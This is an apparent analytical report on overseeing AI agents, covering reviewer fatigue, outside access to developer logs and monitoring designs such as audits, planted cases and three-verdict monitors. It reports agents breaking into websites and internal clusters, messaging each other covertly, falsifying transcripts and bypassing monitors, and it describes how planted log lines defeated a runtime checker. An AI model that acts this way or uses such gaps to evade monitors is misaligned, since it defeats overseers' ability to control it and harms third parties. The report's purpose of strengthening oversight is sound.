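Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. When an agent keeps asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with an answer they saw before forming their own. They fall back on shortcuts when their mental load is heavy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* made the same assumption.

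The second part of the argument is that overseers may lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. A developer who no longer writes code may lose the ability to spot a subtle fault in an agent's code. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can reinforce itself when AI developers use people's responses to train the next agents.

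This position paper does not measure how quickly overseers' skills decline. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports part of its argument. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse reviewers. But the study found no link between experience with AI agents and success at fixing defects. Frequent users might have done worse if heavy use of agents quickly eroded people's ability to check them. The study had 36 participants in one laboratory session each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Measuring a gradual decline would require following the same people for months or years.

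## What can overseers outside the developer know?

People outside the developer usually can't open its logs, so they can't recheck them as an inside reviewer can after misreading one. A regulator, an outside evaluator or the owner of a website that an agent has damaged depends on what the developer finds in its own records and agrees to share.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs. The developer has logs of 90 and notices the misbehaviour in 60. It shows an outside evaluator 40 of those, and after redactions the evaluator's published report describes 25. Readers learn of only a quarter of the cases, and these are probably not a random sample. If the developer withholds transcripts that reveal how its newest models work, readers may conclude that older models cause most of the trouble.

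METR worked under three very different arrangements in 2026:

| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hugging Face attack | Risk of misaligned models | Speed-up of research by AI |
| Evidence | Transcripts and message board, over six days on site | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and staff interviews, over 11 weeks |
| Company's power over the text | Redaction | Redaction and veto | Redaction |
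| Important material removed | None beyond what METR's report notes | None | Most of the most informative evidence |

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read OpenAI's logs only in its San Francisco offices. OpenAI at first invited them for just two days, according to The Indian Express. It also set the dates, and almost all the evidence came from the week of 7–13 July. Fortune (2026) gives that week as the investigation's whole scope.

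The investigators could establish a lot about that week, because they had the agents' reasoning and messages and could test for themselves how complete the transcripts were. For the rest of the two-month incident, readers have to trust OpenAI's own report, which covers the whole period in less depth. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but advisers who work for a company are a weaker check than investigators who publish their own conclusions.

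Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, objected that the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". The agents had also broken into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained secret keys, which Shlegeris thought mattered more for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Redwood supplied one of the three investigators, so he had no obvious reason to belittle their work. His objection doesn't cast doubt on their findings about the agents, but it is a good reason not to treat the report as an assessment of OpenAI's security.

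Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. In response to criticism of the terms, OpenAI said that it had invited the researchers, had supported publication and would use what it learned to better support later investigations.

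An evaluator that depends on a company's invitations has a reason not to offend that company. METR writes in a footnote to its report that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". It takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free model usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Hugging Face report was unflattering, so there is little sign that METR softened its findings. Readers have more reason to worry about questions that an evaluator agrees not to ask.

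Shortly before the investigation, METR said investigators in such cases should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Investigators need the training data because a transcript can show that an agent cheated without showing whether training had rewarded earlier agents for cheating.

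### A review of a report

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument on a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misaligned models.

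A reviewer with such a document can check whether the claims support the conclusion and whether the argument overlooks a danger. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR criticized the method but agreed that the risk is low.

Readers have to trust that Anthropic got the facts in the report right and left out nothing important. A reviewer who reads that a monitor covers certain runs can't tell from that statement whether other runs exist. Anthropic found the transcripts of its January break-in while gathering material for METR, which suggests that a request for raw data can expose gaps that a request for a written argument would not.

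Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions. Even an unused veto makes the published record harder to interpret. If a company blocked two critical reviews out of ten, readers would see eight favourable ones and might not know about the other two. The criticism in the October review is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto this way.

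In an earlier case, METR disclosed how its review had changed. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of a section of Anthropic's February report and an updated one that took account of planned revisions, with an appendix explaining the differences.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. The assessment is a clear example of broad access combined with heavy redaction, though it does not deal with misbehaving agents.

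The access had limits too. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic refused a few requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Readers can examine part of the evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa notes that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty,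 most of which METR thought fitted the data about equally well. The published scores therefore make some acceleration likely but leave its size very uncertain.

Readers depend even more on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the October increase. It also saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same files might have disagreed, and readers cannot judge how likely that is.

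Anthropic's August documents show how much a summary can leave out without being false. The public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. A reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

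METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer unreleased models, according to The Indian Express.

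Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

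This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to a government in confidence. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so outsiders cannot tell how many redactions were made for safety rather than to protect the business.

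The November terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know roughly where it is missing.

### Evidence that outsiders find

Outsiders sometimes find evidence before the developer has reported it, or perhaps noticed it. After the message board on a German wiki was discovered, six independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to communicate, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, which cites Reuters. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry site, a university's link shortener and the personal sites of Polish technology workers. The agents had left messages in comments and page edits, which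 their instructions did not allow, but they had not hacked the sites.

A website's edit history can show exactly what an agent posted and when, even if the developer has lost the transcript. It doesn't contain the agent's instructions or its reasoning, and it may not show which company ran the agent. The developer's transcript can supply this information if someone knows to look for it.

OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases in order of their severity and effect on third parties, and was also examining "spam-like activity". It may therefore have had transcripts of all ten cases without having read them. Starting with serious break-ins is sensible, but the public may then hear of minor cases from outsiders before it hears of them from OpenAI. Outsiders can also find only the traces that agents leave in places outsiders can see, so they would have little chance of noticing a break-in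 inside OpenAI's own network.

Two separate lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. Suppose OpenAI had privately found 20 websites that its agents used for messages, outsiders had found 11, and five were on both lists. OpenAI found five of the outsiders' 11, so its 20 would be about 5/11 of the total. The estimated total is

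*N* = 20 × 11/5 = 44

Together the lists contain 26 different sites, which leaves about 18 that nobody has found. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. If both groups mainly notice busy sites, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. OpenAI would also have to share its list, or at least let somebody count the overlap.

### Tens of thousands of incidents, or six

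Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that in late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of these cases were not public and had caused no known tangible harm. Earlier that month OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, which does not necessarily contradict the larger figure.

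Part of the difference may come from what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident, about 700 if each participating agent counts, or about 17,600 if each recovered action does. Companies also choose how serious a case must be to count. OpenAI did not consider its agents' unexpected contacts with US government websites to be breaches, so a count of breaches would omit them. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That definition includes fabricated results, which a count of break-ins would omit.

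Search effort can change a total just as much. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attempt to get round a safeguard. A perfect search would find about 14 attempts in Anthropic's original 141,006 transcripts and about 48,000 in the 481 million transcripts of its wide scan, even though the agents would be no worse in the larger set.

A company that searches carefully can look much more dangerous than one that hardly searches. To compare two companies, an outsider needs to know how each one defined misalignment and how many runs it searched, and needs an estimate of how many cases its search missed. OpenAI told ITPro in September that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment.

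### Logging and reporting laws

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules about logs only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. It also requires them to monitor the system and to tell the provider and the authorities immediately if they identify a serious incident.

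*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an AI agent counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the logging rules. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, and many of the 2026 incidents happened during such tests.

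A separate rule, Article 55, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days.

The high-risk rules and two American state laws have fixed deadlines for reporting:

| Law | In force | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
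| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

Article 73 sets a maximum number of days for reporting an incident, but the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

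The New York entry follows the description Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave when she signed the Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also started the 72 hours when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The difference matters when an investigation is slow, because a developer that waits until it has determined what happened may spend weeks investigating before the 72 hours begin.

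Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, complained to The Indian Express that reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack was "still voluntary". California's law already makes some reports compulsory, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack might qualify, but the developer is the first to decide whether they do.

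The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified for reporting under California's law, because it injured nobody. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so if the breach had qualified and the 15-day deadline had run from that documentation, a report would have been due by 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia two weeks after that date. Even a report made on time would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Services Australia. Such reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

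None of these reporting deadlines starts if nobody notices the incident. The EU and California do put some pressure on companies to look. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, so a provider that never looked could break the law even if it had no incident to report. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for identifying critical incidents, but the developers largely decide how hard to search.

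California also regulates redactions in the safety documents it requires developers to publish. A developer may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could still obtain it.

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, more than six months after the run. If it had kept the transcript for only six months, the transcript would have been gone by then.

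## Which monitoring designs reduce the risk?

Keeping logs for longer preserves whatever they contain, including their gaps. To avoid confident mistakes, operators also have to change how they collect and check the logs. The table lists the main designs and how far anyone has tried them on AI agents:

| Design | Mistake it prevents | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Register of runs, numbered entries, regular signals | Overlooking missing logs | Common in other software; METR ran a similar check on agents' messages |
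| Planted test cases | Assuming that the monitor works | OpenAI and Anthropic test monitors this way |
| Records of effects | Believing the agent's own account | Recorded agent runs |
| Age labels, and holds on irreversible actions | Treating an old record as current | Holds on agents' tool calls; age limits on invented logs |
| Random audits with weighting | Counting only the cases a monitor flags | Borrowed from survey statistics |
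| Three verdicts | Treating missing evidence as compliance | Proposed for agents |
| Probabilities across gaps | Ignoring the gaps | Simulated logs of a Mars rover |

### Anthropic's changes in August 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes current monitoring at one large developer. Before the break-ins, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

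The main change is a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier detects the behaviour, the delay in noticing it falls from months to almost nothing. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and modified it to avoid giving the model a reason to evade detection.

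Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It asked outside testers to monitor a model's thinking, actions and network activity together, and to end any run that goes beyond the exercise. A network log shows an internet connection even if the model writes that it is in a simulation.

With these changes, evidence arrives sooner and depends less on the model's own account, but they do less to show what is missing. The post gives no percentage for "most" and no detection rate for the new classifier. It also reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

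### Making gaps countable

To count missing logs, an overseer needs a list of the runs that should have produced logs. The best place to keep this list is a service that every run has to use, such as the one that issues agents' credentials. The service records when each run starts and ends, and each day a program lists the runs that have no logs. Anthropic's first search for break-ins failed partly because the company had no list of the runs that could reach the internet.

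Numbered entries reveal gaps within a run, but Claude Code's numbering restarts with each process. An operator could save the counter outside the process and end every log with an entry giving the total. Nian, Yuan and colleagues suggest in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that logs may also need markers for the start and end of each phase, such as a retry or a request for approval. Without these markers, an auditor cannot tell whether a phase never happened or just wasn't recorded.

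Someone may also alter the entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Aegis, a program built by Nian and colleagues, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In their own tests, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen the result. A hash chain doesn't reveal that someone has deleted the newest entries unless a copy of the latest fingerprint is stored elsewhere, and it doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

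When messages arrive on a regular schedule, a monitor can detect that one is missing. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, give the theoretical example of a Mars rover that receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes, usually an empty "ping". If no message arrives, the rover can infer that it missed one, which in this example has a 90% chance of being a ping and a 10% chance of being a command to stop or change speed. The rover can also query nearby rovers about what they received at that time.

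A monitor's regular signal should go all the way to the person who would receive an alert, so that the manager in the silent-channel calculation has a reason to trust the silence. The signal should also include a count of what the monitor has read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's conversations with contractors. A count of the conversations the classifiers had read could have exposed this failure.

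According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a setting meant for internal testing turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. A daily report showing about 400,000 conversations and none classified would have revealed the fault within a day. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations, and its staff checked 62 high-risk ones and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

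Operators can also compare their logs with records that the agent cannot edit. If the model's provider bills a company for 2 billion tokens and the company's logs account for 1.9 billion, 5% of the tokens are missing from the logs. METR did something similar when it traced sampled messages to the agents' transcripts. The main difficulty is preparation, because both sets of records need matching identifiers.

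A simpler check is to watch the size of the log. CNCF's engineers track how fast their audit log grows, since sudden growth can mean that an agent is out of control. Adding an alarm for a sudden drop would take little extra work, and might have alerted OpenAI to its missing audit entries months before customers complained.

### Planted cases

Engineers can measure the sensitivity of the whole monitoring process, from a harmful action to a person recognising it, by staging harmful runs with dummy data at unannounced times and following each one through every step. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage.

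Suppose a company plants 40 test cases. The monitor flags 36, the later filters pass on 30 of those, and reviewers recognise 24. The sensitivity of the whole process is 60%, with a 95% range of about 43% to 75%. Of the 16 missed cases, the monitor lost only four, while the filters and reviewers lost six each, so buying a better monitor would not prevent most of the misses.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test. If those attacks were a random sample of similar attacks, we could be 95% confident that Aegis blocks at least about 94% of such attacks. The test did not measure whether people make the right decision when Aegis refers a call to them.

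Realistic planted cases take time to write, and they become less useful as developers tune the monitor to catch them. Reviewers may also dismiss a real alert as a drill, so a supervisor needs a private list of the planted cases to check whether an alert is real before anyone shuts down a live system.

### Evidence of effects

Many descriptions of agents leave out how anyone would check their work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public papers, benchmarks and other documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But a trace of an agent's call to another program doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anyone independently checked the result.

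To check an agent's claim that it changed no customer data, an overseer can compare the database before and after the run. This takes engineering work to connect the records, and reviewers need access to more systems. Overseers also need to check the agent's steps, because a run can produce a correct result while breaking rules. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), an agent correctly answers the same question about some code in two runs, but it follows all three procedural rules in one run and breaks all three in the other.

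Attackers can also plant false evidence in the records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with runtime verification, in which a program checks a log against formal rules. The study used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which malicious instructions are hidden in emails and other data to hijack an agent. One rule flagged any bank transfer to an account that had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient. It flagged 70% of the successful attacks on banking tasks, but also six of 25 harmless runs.

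The researchers then planted a single line that made the attacker look like a known contact, and 94% of the flagged transfers passed the check. A similar trick eliminated 99% of the flags from a rule about email recipients. The researchers then changed the rules to trust a contact only if it appeared in the results of a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the planted lines from working, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

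The weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results when there were no planted lines, so a test without an attacker could not have revealed the difference between them. The stronger rule would still fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or take over the system that answered it.

### Age labels and holds

A dashboard should show when the record behind each status was made, for example "normal at 09:10, six hours ago". If a status combines several records, the label should give the age of the oldest. This takes little work to add, but it only helps someone who is looking at the dashboard.

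A hold makes an agent's action, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, wait until software confirms that the log is complete up to the last minute and that the monitor has read it. The hold works even if nobody is watching. CNCF's engineers recommend that tool calls never wait for the logging server, but a hold on a short list of irreversible actions wouldn't delay most calls. If two of a session's 92 calls each wait 30 seconds, the session takes a minute longer. If the logging server is down for an hour, agents can still read files and run tests but cannot delete anything.

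Alerts often come too late for a person to act on them unless the software stops the agent. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. The rules gave a warning before the final harmful call in 52% of the attacks, only at that call in 18%, and never in 30%. The early warnings typically came just one tool call before the harmful one.

Approvals can also go out of date. In another test, Kekatos and colleagues allowed an agent to export data only if somebody had consented in the previous 24 hours. The check accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and rejected one made after 48 hours. They invented the logs for this test because none of the three collections of agent runs they studied contained timestamps. The test shows that software can enforce such a limit, but not how well it works in practice.

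### Random audits and weighting

If people read only the runs that a monitor flags, they learn nothing about the bad runs it misses. They can estimate how many it misses by auditing a random sample of the unflagged runs.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 runs and flags 5,000. People read all 5,000 and find that 50 are bad. They also read 950 of the 95,000 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find that two are bad. Each sampled run represents 100 unflagged runs, so the monitor missed an estimated 200 bad runs. Adding the 50 it caught gives an estimated total of 250, so the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 50/250, or 20%.

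In general, each reviewed run should have a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. People read every flagged run, so those have a weight of 1, and the audited runs have a weight of 100. Without the weights, the company would calculate that 52 of 5,950 runs were bad, or 0.87%. The weighted rate is 250 in 100,000, or 0.25%.

An estimate based on two bad runs is very uncertain. The 95% range for the number of missed cases is roughly 24 to 722, so the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 6% to 67%. That is enough to reject a claim that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs, but not to tell whether it catches a tenth or half of them. If people read 3,800 unflagged runs and found eight bad ones, the range for sensitivity would narrow to about 11–37%, but at ten minutes a run, the audit would take 633 hours instead of 158.

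The company could concentrate its audits on riskier runs. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged runs used live credentials. Auditors might read 500 of those and 450 of the other 90,000. If they found two bad runs in the first group and none in the second, the best estimate would be 20 missed cases, but by the rule of three, the second group could still contain up to 600.

Auditors' mistakes can also distort the sensitivity estimate. If they overlook half the bad runs in both groups, the true counts are twice as high, but the monitor's sensitivity is still 20%. They may do worse on unflagged runs, where no alert points to a suspicious step. If they overlook half the bad runs only among unflagged runs, the monitor has missed 400 and its sensitivity is 11%. Planting known bad runs in the audit sample would help measure how often auditors overlook them.

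Weighting also matters when the monitor itself reads only a sample. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic's offline monitors of internal traffic read all of one kind of model output from common agent programs, 5% of another kind, and 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents. If there were ten flags at each of these rates, the 30 flags would represent 10, 200 and 40 cases, or 250 in total.

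### Sampling at the start or the end of a run

Operators who cannot keep every log can have software decide at random, when each run starts, whether to record all of it or none of it. This adds little overhead, and the agent's behaviour can't affect the choice, so the sampling weights are easy to calculate. However, this method misses most rare cases. If 100 of 100,000 runs are bad, a 1% sample will contain one bad run on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

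Software can instead decide which logs to keep after each run ends, saving those with errors, high costs or flags from a monitor. Suppose this saves 2,000 logs, including those of 30 of the 100 bad runs. Investigators have much more evidence, but an estimate based only on the saved logs would put the rate of bad runs at 1.5% when the true rate is 0.1%. The operator also has to store every log until its run ends, which could take 34 hours. If a crash destroys that temporary store, the lost logs may include those of the most interesting runs.

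The two methods work well together. The company could keep the 2,000 unusual logs and a random 1% of the other 98,000, counting each of the 980 random logs as 100 when it estimates the number of bad runs. The estimate would be correct on average, but it could easily be 30 one month and 230 the next.

When an agent starts subagents, the software should record them if and only if it records the agent, or the log will contain only part of the work. The software should also hide from the agents whether it is recording, because an agent that knew it wasn't being recorded might behave differently.

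### Monitors with three verdicts

An ordinary monitor either raises an alarm or does not. If it stays silent, an overseer can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or the log was too incomplete to show a violation. A monitor with three verdicts (satisfied, violated and inconclusive) makes this distinction. Suppose a person must approve a run before the agent deletes anything:

| Log of a finished run | Verdict | Reason |
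|---|---|---|
| approve, delete | Satisfied | Approval came first |
| approve, gap | Satisfied | Any deletion in the gap came after approval |
| delete, gap | Violated | Nothing in the gap can change the order |
| read, gap, delete | Inconclusive | The gap may contain an approval |

Like the diagnoser for discrete-event systems, the monitor checks everything that could have happened in the gap and gives a definite verdict only if every possibility leads to the same one. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that tracks such gaps throughout a monitor's calculations, so that its results remain valid.

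Some monitors have an extra verdict for when their own assumptions fail. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) calls this "out-of-model". Suppose a monitor assumes that a test has no internet access, and the log then shows a reply from a public website. An "out-of-model" verdict would prompt someone to check the test's setup, which is what Anthropic needed during its incidents.

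Nian and colleagues propose three verdicts for monitoring agents, "comply", "violate" and "undecidable". They show that leaving a single field out of a log's format can make every rule that needs that field undecidable, no matter how many events the log contains.

In the AgentDojo experiment, a monitor applying the five general rules, such as requiring approval before an irreversible action, flagged 70% of successful attacks but also 29% of harmless runs. AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and can't approve anything later, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. A three-verdict monitor that treated approvals as unrecorded would have marked all these cases inconclusive. Those verdicts wouldn't have claimed more than the log supported, but they wouldn't have helped anyone find the attacks either.

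Better logs can solve this if people have a chance to approve actions. In τ-bench, a test that requires agents to ask before they change anything, 52.5% of the recorded runs contained explicit permission before a change. Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format with 12 fields, including the time, an approval number and the system's state before and after the action. They argue that recording these adds little overhead, because the software that runs the agent already has the information when it makes a tool call. Staff still have to follow up the inconclusive verdicts, and may start to ignore them if there are too many.

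### Probabilities across gaps

Many inconclusive logs still make some verdicts more likely than others. In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011) calculate how likely a program is to have followed a rule when part of its log is missing. They use a hidden Markov model, which represents the program as moving between unseen states. Each state has a probability of leading to each of the others and of producing each kind of log entry. They estimate these probabilities from complete logs.

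Their example is a Mars rover. Every command must end in success, without a failure first. Suppose the log reads:

Command, Dispatch, [one missing entry], Command

A monitor that ignored the gap would report that the first command never finished, while a three-verdict monitor would report that the log is inconclusive. In the example model, a result follows a dispatch 93% of the time, and 97% of results are successes. Before the last entry arrives, the chance that the missing entry was a success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. The last entry is a new command, which the model allows at this point only if the missing entry was a result, so the chance of success rises to 97%.

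This calculation assumes that records of successes and failures are equally likely to go missing. If records of failures were ten times as likely to go missing, the odds of failure would rise from 3:97 to 30:97, and the chance of success would fall to 76%. The method is therefore risky when the agent may be deleting evidence.

Stoller and colleagues tested their method on simulated rover logs after hiding 47% of the events. They grouped the logs by the calculated probability that the rover had followed the rule, then compared each group's average probability with the share of its logs in which the rover had followed it. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. The test conditions favoured the method, because the monitor was given the number of missing events and the command each one belonged to.

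A language model's next action is much harder to predict than a rover's next log entry, so the method is better suited to the software around an agent, such as a system that requests, grants and revokes access keys.

The calculation can also require a lot of computation. Bartocci and Grosu (2013) report in *Monitoring with uncertainty* that the original version often added more than ten times the overhead of simply monitoring the events. Later versions reduce this by storing results in tables or using random simulations. The paper also describes checks of the program's state at the end of a gap, which require little computation. The equivalent for an agent might be to check whether the database still exists and who is connected to it.

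### Privacy, storage, overload and false confidence

Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with privacy laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible. They don't establish which privacy methods would keep enough detail for an audit. CNCF's engineers remove sensitive content from tool outputs before logging them. A register, entry numbers and regular signals need no customer data. Random audits need full text, but a company could encrypt it, limit who can read it and delete it after the audit.

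Storage is a weaker objection. Even if 100,000 runs each made 92 tool calls and every output reached Claude Code's default limit of 60 KB, the outputs would total about 550 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Having people or models read them would cost far more.

Reviewer overload is harder to solve. Reid and colleagues warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless tool calls, which would mean about one false alarm in an average session of 92 calls. More precise rules can help. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule against all bank transfers with the one about unknown accounts, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. A team that can read 200 runs a week could also reserve 150 for the most serious flags and 50 for random audits, so that the audits continue even when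 there are many alerts.

More data can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, especially when the extra records repeat the same source. A company can test for this by giving some reviewers a short log of a planted case and others the full log. Before learning the answer, each reviewer writes down the probability that the run is bad. The company then groups these judgements as Stoller and colleagues grouped their logs. If average confidence is 70% with the short log and 90% with the full log, but both groups are right only 70% of the time, the extra data is making reviewers overconfident.

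### What an assessment should state

Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" with six questions about an agent system. It covers which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, who is responsible for an action, what protects the log from changes and what happens if logs are missing. These questions describe the system well, but a judgement about what agents did in a particular month also needs numbers. An assessment based on the audit and the planted cases above might state:

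- **Coverage and its denominator:** The register lists 104,000 runs in September. Logs survive for 100,000 of them, or 96%, and the monitor read all of these. The register leaves out agents that staff run on their own laptops.
- **Lag:** The logs are complete up to 18:00 on 30 September. Half of the alerts reached a person within 40 minutes, but one in twenty took more than two days.
- **Sensitivity:** The monitor flagged 36 of 40 planted cases (90%). The random audit puts its sensitivity to real cases at 20%, with a 95% range of 6% to 67%. The planted cases were probably too easy.
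- **Bounds:** The logged runs probably include between 74 and 772 bad ones. If all 4,000 unlogged runs were bad too, the total could be as high as 4,772, or 4.6% of all runs.
- **What would change the conclusion:** The company will audit 300 of the unlogged runs using the database's own records. If it finds even one unauthorized deletion, it will take live credentials away from every agent whose runs are not fully logged.
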